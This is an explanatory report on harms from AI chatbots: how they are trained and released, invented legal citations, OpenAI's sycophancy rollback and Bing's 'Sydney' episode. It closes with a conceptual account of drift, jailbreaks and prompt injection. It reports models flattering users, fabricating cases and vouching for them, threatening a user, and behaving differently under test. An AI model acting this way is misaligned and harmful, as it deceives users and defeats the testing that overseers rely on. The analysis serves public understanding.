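# Public harms from generative AI chatbots, and how the speed of their release affects what is caught and fixed

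## How chatbots are built, tested and released

A chatbot is a product that converses with users in ordinary language, typed or spoken. It runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it one fragment at a time. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, an early conversational program that picked key words out of a typed sentence and returned stock replies. It troubled him that people so readily believed the program understood them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) quotes his remark that even very short use could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

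Chatbots came into mass use after the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have since released their own. Ghosh and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025.

As chatbots have come into use, they have given lawyers court cases that do not exist and become hostile in conversations with journalists. Families have also sued over deaths in which, they allege, a chatbot played a part. Companies compete, and a product released early has usually had less testing, so haste may explain some public failures but not others. To tell which, we need to know what a company checks before a launch and what it can still change afterwards.

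A *hallucination* is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. *Steering* means pushing a chatbot, on purpose or by accident, into outputs its maker did not intend. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's own good. The chatbot format makes all three problems worse. A search engine returns a list of sources that the reader can compare, whereas a chatbot commonly returns one answer and, Ghosh and colleagues argue, rarely signals that the answer is open to dispute. They did not test this experimentally, but anyone who has used both products can check the contrast.

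### How a model becomes a product

The company starts by gathering a large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). During *pre-training*, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable in future predictions. The penalty for each prediction is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If that probability was 50%, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. Training aims to reduce the total penalty across all the text.

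This training produces a base model. It continues text fluently and reproduces many facts, because training penalizes it less when it gives a high probability to "Paris" after "the capital of France is". But it makes a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. The penalty also measures whether text is likely, not whether it is true, which is partly why chatbots hallucinate.

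*Post-training* turns the base model into one that answers users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage. The company published it on 2 May, days after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system rates them using a set of reward signals. The system then adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

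A reward signal is any measure that turns an answer into a score. OpenAI's signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. These aims can conflict, so each signal's weight matters as much as the choice of signals.

Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan, and training scores two possible replies on correctness and user approval. In this invented example, a frank reply gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.58. If approval carries 60% and correctness 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.60, and training will push the model towards flattery, although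 what counts as correct has not changed. OpenAI uses more than two signals and gave no figures for their weights, but it says their relative weighting shapes the model's final behaviour.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in what models can do come increasingly from post-training, the techniques that developers apply after initial training. A company can change how its chatbot behaves often because post-training does not require a new base model. Each of OpenAI's regular updates to ChatGPT involves new post-training. Staff often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch.

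The public uses the model only as part of a larger system. The company writes a *system prompt*, which gives the model standing instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects before the user's first message. Filters, which are separate programs, check the user's message or the chatbot's answer and can block either one. Many chatbots also have a memory, which stores details from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model receives in later ones.

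A company can change some of these parts much faster than others. A system prompt is text, and an edit to it can take effect the same night. Changing the model requires another round of post-training. Memory makes testing harder because two people who use the same model on the same day may get different answers, and a tester with an empty account does not see what a user with a year of stored conversations sees. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

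### From candidate to launch

OpenAI's May 2025 post also describes how the company reviewed a candidate, meaning a finished model it had not yet launched. The post is unusually specific about which checks could block a launch, but it is the company's own account, written after a public embarrassment, and other companies may work differently.

Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions that staff run on a candidate model without users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Staff can easily repeat these tests and compare two versions, but the tests reveal a fault only if someone has thought to write questions about it.

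OpenAI's internal experts partly made up for that by spending significant time talking with each new model before launch, to catch what automated tests and user statistics might miss. The company informally calls these conversations "vibe checks" and concedes that they involve judgment and taste.

OpenAI used safety evaluations to check whether the model met its safety standards. These mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. Models that might be at the frontier, meaning among the most capable in existence, got further tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Frontier models and risky new kinds of product also went through *red teaming*, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the system fail before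 it is released. Under these criteria, OpenAI could release a routine update to an existing model without severe-risk tests or red teaming. For big launches, OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a report on a model's safety tests and known risks.

A candidate that had passed the safety checks and looked like an improvement went into an *A/B test*. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

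In the spring of 2025, the only checks OpenAI described as "blocking" were its safety evaluations, which included the frontier tests and red teaming. The other checks informed a decision by staff, who could hold a model back if an expert disliked it or the A/B test went badly, but no rule required them to. OpenAI was still extending its tests for hallucination and deception, and had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no launch test for sycophancy. A chatbot's willingness to help someone build a bomb was therefore formal grounds for stopping a release, but its tendency to invent facts generally was not. In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns from then on, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned an early "alpha" phase for volunteers for some launches.

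Companies may still release a model after a worrying test result. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because more models now distinguish between a test and real use. A model that behaves differently in the two can pass a test it should fail.

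After deciding to release the April 2025 update, OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday they started a *rollback*, withdrawing the new version and restoring the earlier one. This took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The rollback ended about four days after the rollout had finished.

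### Three meanings of release speed

People who say a company released a chatbot too fast can mean any of three things. *Testing time* is how long the company tests a model before launch. *Rollout speed* is how quickly the launched version reaches all users. *Update frequency* is how often the company changes the product afterwards.

OpenAI rolled out the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o over two days but did not state how many days of testing had come before. It counted five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, which gives a rough update frequency. New versions can follow each other much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI presented a new version of its GPT Sol model only a week after the previous one, as the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reported in *20 novinek od OpenAI* (2026).

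The three can vary independently. A company might test for six months and then move every user to the new model in an afternoon, so any fault the tests missed reaches everyone at once. Another might test for a week and then use a *staged rollout*, releasing the model to growing groups of users so that faults appear while few people are exposed. Both companies could be described as moving too fast, but the remedies differ. More testing would do little for the first company if its tests check for the wrong problems, while a slower rollout would help it a good deal.

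Frequent updates can introduce errors as well as fix them. Each change needs its own tests, and a company that makes many changes will be tempted to test each one lightly. Yet the system-prompt edit on that Sunday night was also a rapid change, and a rule that slowed all changes equally would have slowed the repair too. The definition of a release also matters, because an edit to a system prompt or a filter can alter a chatbot's behaviour for every user, and a company that checks only new models will not examine it.

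### What scale does to a fault

ChatGPT had a million users five days after its launch. OpenAI has since published a weekly figure at irregular intervals.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
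| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), an account of its developer conference on 29 September. Most of the earlier figures appear in a list in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Those for 2025 also appear in Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. All the figures originally come from OpenAI, which has an incentive to report large numbers.

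It is unclear when the product first reached a billion weekly users. On 31 July 2026 CTV News reported the company's announcement of more than a billion "active users", without specifying whether the figure was weekly or monthly. IT之家 dates the first billion weekly users to the end of August. Either way, the product had around half a billion weekly users at the time of the April 2025 update and more than twice as many eighteen months later.

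Testing before launch can miss a rare fault that would affect thousands of people afterwards. Suppose a fault seriously affects one user in 100,000 in a given week, which is 12,000 people a week among 1.2 billion users. If 10,000 testers, a very large panel, used the chatbot as the public would for a week before launch, the chance that even one of them would encounter the fault would be about 10%. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 300,000 testers, or the same 10,000 for 30 weeks. Longer testing does make rare faults more likely to be found, but progress is slow at this rate, and a tester who knows where to look will usually find the fault sooner than a large group that does not.

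An A/B test reaches enough people for the fault to appear, but the fault is hard to see in the results. If 1% of users get the new version, 12 million people try it and about 120 of them meet the fault within the week. The company looks at aggregate ratings and usage, and 120 bad experiences don't visibly change an average across 12 million people. Some of the 120 may even have pressed thumbs up, if the harm came from being told what they wanted to hear.

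If a fault appears in nearly every conversation, as a change of tone would, a handful of testers will run into it on the first morning, so a lack of time can't explain why it was missed. Stopping the launch then depends on whether anyone recognises it as a fault and has the authority to act.

The speed of a rollout affects how many people a fault reaches before the company notices it. If the one-in-100,000 fault reaches every user on the same day and the company takes a week to notice, it has already affected the 12,000 people. If only 1% of users have the new version during that week, it affects 120. But a smaller group may take longer to produce a complaint that someone at the company reads, so a staged rollout protects people only if the company watches for individual reports of harm and waits for them before expanding the release.

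## Invented court cases: why chatbots state falsehoods with confidence

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries in international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for precedents to support an argument that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

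In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel (2023), the federal judge who heard the case, later reconstructed the search. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal decisions. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy paused the time limit. ChatGPT replied with general remarks on the law and the conclusion he wanted, but cited no cases. It made up cases when he then asked it to provide case law, show specific holdings and show more cases.

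One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a court, a docket number, a citation in standard form and the names of three real judges. The docket number and citation belonged to other cases, and one of the judges sat on a different court. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The decision introduces a wrongful-death claim by Susan Varghese, then describes how an airline turned Anish Varghese away from an overbooked flight. It also cites other decisions that do not exist. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

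Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023, having read it only for style. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had already looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but on 25 April he and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, presenting them as parts of real decisions.

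Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. Schwartz first implied that he had asked before filing, then said that he had asked only in May, after the judge had threatened sanctions. Castel counted the conflicting accounts against him. Either way, the question was useless as a check, because the same model had produced the citation and had no more information the second time.

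On 25 May, twelve weeks after the filing, the lawyers admitted what had happened. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. But he found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the brief without checking any of the cases, and that both men had acted in bad faith in what they told the court after others questioned the cases. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth in March or April.

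### The cases that followed

Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled hoping that the story's wide coverage would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, a hope he now calls naive. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI (2026), a seller of legal data, reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Another 885 involve people representing themselves.

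Charlotin's count includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many of these cases ended in a warning. Vaquill AI counted 116 professional sanctions among the 587 American entries that involve lawyers. More people now use chatbots and more judges know what to look for, so the total could rise even if each new model were more accurate than the last. Nobody knows how many filings written with AI had no errors, or had errors that nobody noticed.

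Chatbots have invented testimony as well as precedents. In 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt over a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT for a client appealing a murder conviction. The brief contained testimony from "wholly fabricated witnesses", including a police officer, according to the order quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026). Aarons admitted he had not verified the brief before signing it. The court fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. Fake witnesses are harder to spot than fake precedents, because a reader can look up a precedent in a legal database but needs the trial record to check a witness.

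Penalties have grown heavier too. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had filed briefs citing nonexistent cases in a deportation matter. Varona's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported that they had not checked citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers. Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge whose law clerk used an AI tool to draft an order. The order cited a nonexistent decision and relied on statements from fictitious people, and in October an appeals court removed the judge from the case.

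### Why a model invents facts

Most of these people assumed, as Schwartz had, that a chatbot retrieves cases from somewhere. A language model without a search tool generates a citation the way it generates any other text, by choosing likely next words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that this process must produce some falsehoods, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

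Their argument compares two tasks. In the first, a model generates statements. In the second, it only has to sort statements into valid and invalid. The test for the second task draws half its statements from the true training text and half at random from plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test: it labels a statement valid if it would generate that statement with a probability above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

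error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The factor of two comes from how the test mixes its statements. Falsehoods make up half of the test, so each of the E falsehoods has a weight of 1/(2E). The model accepts a falsehood as valid only if it would generate it with a probability above 1/E, which is twice that weight. The test also counts an error when the model rejects a true statement because it gives that statement too little probability. If the model is well calibrated, the missing probability must have gone to other statements below the threshold, where falsehoods usually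 far outnumber truths.

Suppose a model must state the birthdays of people whose birthdays never appeared in its training text. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, ignoring leap years. The model has no information about which date is right, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so in the sorting test the model labels every date invalid and gets half the answers wrong. The minimum error rate is twice that half, or 100%, minus V/E, which is 1/364. That comes to 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

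The result depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes it small, because if δ were large, simply scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce its training penalty. Some systems would never hallucinate, such as a program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know". But such a program would be a poor model of language, and pre-training is meant to produce a good one.

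Counting the facts that appear only once in the training text allows a more specific prediction. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species the birdwatcher has not seen before. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem lowers this minimum by a correction that shrinks as the training set grows, from about 12 percentage points with a million examples to half a point with a billion.

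A legal citation resembles a birthday in this respect. Its form is regular and appears many thousands of times in the training text, so a model can reproduce it perfectly. But which case begins on page 1339 of volume 925 is arbitrary, and the training text may mention it once or never. This would explain why *Varghese* looked right in everything except the facts, although the theorem concerns averages and cannot explain why ChatGPT produced any particular case.

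Other hallucinations are easier to fix. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. A better model can remove this kind of error, but it cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

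The theory also uses a narrow idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026), a later mathematical paper, points out that in the framework this work grew out of, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote anything, even something true, that was not in Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains errors, which a model can repeat, so they expect real error rates to be higher than their minimum.

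### Why training does not remove the guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's tests discourage it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, which uses a graded scale, might give some, but could still rate such an answer below a fair one that contained a hallucination.

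They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*. With a 3-point deduction and a 60% chance of being right, that is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model does better to abstain and score zero. The table shows how the size of the deduction changes the choice.

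| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a deduction of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

OpenAI gave an example when it announced the paper in September 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for models, its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the older model first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With 3 points off for each error, the older model would average about −2.0 points a question and the newer one about −0.6.

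This makes the grading argument plausible. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but they do not measure how much of any chatbot's guessing comes from that scoring. Users who prefer a definite answer to "I don't know" could also push a company toward chatbots that guess, even if every benchmark changed.

### How often chatbots are wrong

How often chatbots hallucinate depends heavily on the questions they are asked, so there is no single rate. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest tests of chatbots on ordinary questions, in this case about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They judged accuracy, sourcing,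 the separation of fact from opinion, and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, and 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%.

The 20% figure is closer to a hallucination rate than the widely reported 45%, though it still includes answers that had once been true. The assessors also worked for organisations with a stake in how chatbots treat their journalism. Still, about one in five answers had a major error, even though these chatbots could search the web.

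Commercial legal research tools hallucinate too, even though they retrieve real documents and then have a model write an answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The tool can retrieve the wrong document, or the model can misdescribe the right one. Similar failures cause some wrong medical answers and errors in Google's search summaries.

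All these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the figures are a poor estimate of the error rates of current chatbots.

### Who answers for a false statement

Schwartz and Aarons bore the consequences of what ChatGPT had written, and OpenAI was not a party to either case. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI itself for defamation. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT described the suit as accusing Walters of embezzling the group's money, but the real complaint did not mention him. Riehl soon established that the summary was false and never published it.

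A state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong and Riehl had not believed it. She also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor damage. His lawyer had argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents statements about people. The judge answered that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. One trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one relied heavily on the reader being unusually sceptical. A claimant who lost a job because an employer believed the chatbot would present a different case.

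In Canada, a customer who believed a chatbot's false answer won damages from the company that used it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the discount, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

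laoujin (2026), in *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*, presents the ruling as the end of the "the AI did it" defence. That is too strong for a small-claims decision with no binding force elsewhere. Moffatt's conversation also took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the wrong answer may not have come from a language model at all. The principle would apply either way: a business that puts a chatbot on its own website to answer customers has a hard time disowning the answers. Walters was suing the maker of a general tool over an answer that its only reader had rejected.

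### Whether a slower release would have helped

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it told users that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company said the fault was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth against which to check answers, and because training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions that it could answer correctly. Another six months of testing would mostly have produced more examples of the same fault.

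A test can prevent harm from a known fault only if a bad result stops the launch. Two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, bad results on OpenAI's hallucination tests still generally did not stop a launch. The company promised in May 2025 to change this, but it is hard to decide how many errors to allow. Allowing none would have kept every general chatbot off the market. A company could have limited confident errors without penalizing the model for declining to answer, but if it had done so alone, its model would have answered fewer questions than its competitors' models.

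The speed of the rollout is more likely to have mattered in *Mata*. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public all at once, and Schwartz was using it within about three months, before most lawyers had heard that it could invent a case. A staged release might have let that knowledge spread first, but it would have done little to prevent the later filings. American courts dealt with 4 filings of this kind by lawyers in 2023 and 207 in 2025, when the danger was well known and lawyers had had two years to learn about it.

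OpenAI could have prevented some of the harm if it had used extra time to build a citation check into the product. Software with access to a legal database can easily check whether a cited case exists, and Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have looked up each citation. A chatbot that checked each case before displaying it would have withheld *Varghese*. The check would still miss a real case that the chatbot misdescribes. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in court documents, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Looking up each citation would therefore catch about half of these errors, and someone would still have to read the cases to find the rest.

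## Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023: how users steer a chatbot off course

Ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It combined web search with an early version of GPT‑4, an OpenAI model that the public had not yet seen. Microsoft announced it a day after Google announced a rival, Bard. People had to sign up for a limited preview, and Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft planned to extend it to millions of users within weeks.

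| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | By its own account, Microsoft begins testing a chat feature in India |
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains on Microsoft's forum about a rude chatbot |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens the new Bing to people who sign up |
| 14 February | The press reports "unhinged" replies |
| 15 February | Microsoft says that long conversations can confuse the model |
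| 16 February | A New York Times columnist describes the chatbot's declaration of love |
| 17 February | Microsoft limits users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day |
| About 22 February | Microsoft raises the limits to 6 and 60 |
| 8 March | Microsoft raises them to 10 and 120 |
| 1 June | Microsoft raises them to 30 and 300 |

Bing's chatbot got facts wrong, as ChatGPT did, but it became notorious for hostile or infatuated replies. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) reported a reply about feeling sad and scared. *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reported that the chatbot threatened Marvin von Hagen, who had published its system prompt. When a reporter at The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft, the chatbot claimed to have spied on its developers through their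 webcams, which was almost certainly false.

The columnist, Kevin Roose, had discussed psychology with the chatbot and asked about its inner desires, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents. It told him that its real name was Sydney (Microsoft's internal code name), that it loved him and that he was not happily married. GeekWire reported that the exchange disturbed Roose so much that he could not sleep.

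Microsoft's own figures gave little sign of this, because a few alarming conversations barely change an overall approval rate. Its post of 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, reported that 71% of testers, in more than 169 countries, had given the chatbot-written answers a thumbs-up.

### The complaints from India

Four days after the Roose column, Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, pointed to a thread on Microsoft's support forum. A user in India had written that a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving, and quoted it calling the user "either ignorant or stubborn". The user posted this a week before ChatGPT's release and eleven weeks before the Bing launch.

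*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the chatbot had told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing.

Mollman (2023) cautioned that no one had independently confirmed the exchange, but it is probably genuine. A misspelling of "Sydney" appears in the thread months before the name became widely known, and Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a chatbot in India. Digital Trends reported that the trial also covered Indonesia.

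Shortly before the thread resurfaced, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, wrote that the company had received "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour in a year of running Sydney in several markets. Matsakis reported that Parakhin later conceded his staff seemed to have missed some cases.

It is harder to establish which model the Indian users were talking to. Microsoft told Matsakis that the trial had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models", so its length does not show how long the company tested the model it launched in February 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more damaging account in a 2024 article published by the NZ Herald. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 trial had used GPT‑4. People had also told him that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two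 companies that reviewed new models for major risks. In his account, the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

In 2024 Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the trial had used GPT‑4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released GPT‑4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. In April 2026 the Indian news site Madhyamam reported, in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, that Microsoft had confirmed after a magazine investigation that it had tested GPT‑4 on Bing in India. That would make Shaw's denial false, but one short article about another publication's work is weak evidence, so the question remains open.

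OpenAI warned Microsoft against rushing to use its technology "without training it more", according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report quoted in HKCERT's *Report Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready*. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* dates the warning to early 2023, at most weeks before the launch. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the partnership. It also reported, and the Lokmat Times repeated, that Microsoft had a motive for haste because some of its staff feared ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing.

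### Why a model follows the wrong text

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. In a product like Bing, the sequence also includes text from web pages the search found. Markers show where each part begins, and post-training teaches the model to give the company's instructions more weight than a stranger's web page. But this is a tendency learned from examples, and it can fail on text unlike those examples.

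In conventional software, a programmer can keep a database's commands separate from its data, so if a customer types "delete all records" into the surname field, the database stores those words as a surname. A language model has no such separation, because it processes instructions and quotations in the same way. Developers also cannot simply make the model disregard everything outside the system prompt, because it has to use the text of a page to summarise it.

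*Drift* is a gradual departure from the intended behaviour over a long conversation, and it can happen without the user meaning it to. If the company's instructions, the system prompt, are 1,000 words long and each question and reply together add 200 words, the instructions make up half of the text the model receives after 5 exchanges and 9% after 50. The model therefore predicts its next words from text that comes increasingly from the conversation, although a passage's influence is not proportional to its length.

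The chatbot's replies add to the problem because they become part of that material. In stories and online arguments, someone who sounds hurt in one line usually sounds hurt in the next. One hurt reply from the model therefore makes another more likely, and a user who asks what is wrong makes it more likely still. Roose's questions about hidden desires had a similar effect, since much of what people have written about machines with hidden desires is fiction in which the machines want to escape.

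Microsoft's explanation fits this mechanism. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft published no experiment to support either claim. The effect of tone would also apply to short conversations, since a user can be hostile from the first message. Drift did little lasting damage in a search engine, but it becomes dangerous when safeguards weaken during a long conversation with someone in distress, which plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege has happened.

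A *jailbreak* is a message written to make a chatbot break its developer's rules. Post-training gives the model many examples of requests to answer and to refuse, and the model has to generalise from them. A jailbreak makes a forbidden request look more like the ones the model learned to answer than the ones it learned to refuse, for instance by disguising its purpose. Once the developer knows about that form of the request, it can train the model to refuse it, but the request can be put in an enormous number of other forms. Unlike drift, a jailbreak can work in a single message.

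A user can also be the victim when someone else manipulates the chatbot. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the chatbot will read, such as a web page. If a user asks an innocent question and the search retrieves that page, the chatbot follows the hidden instructions in its reply, so the attacker never needs to talk to it. Greshake and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, released in the month of the Bing launch. They classified its possible harms and demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and on Bing Chat itself.

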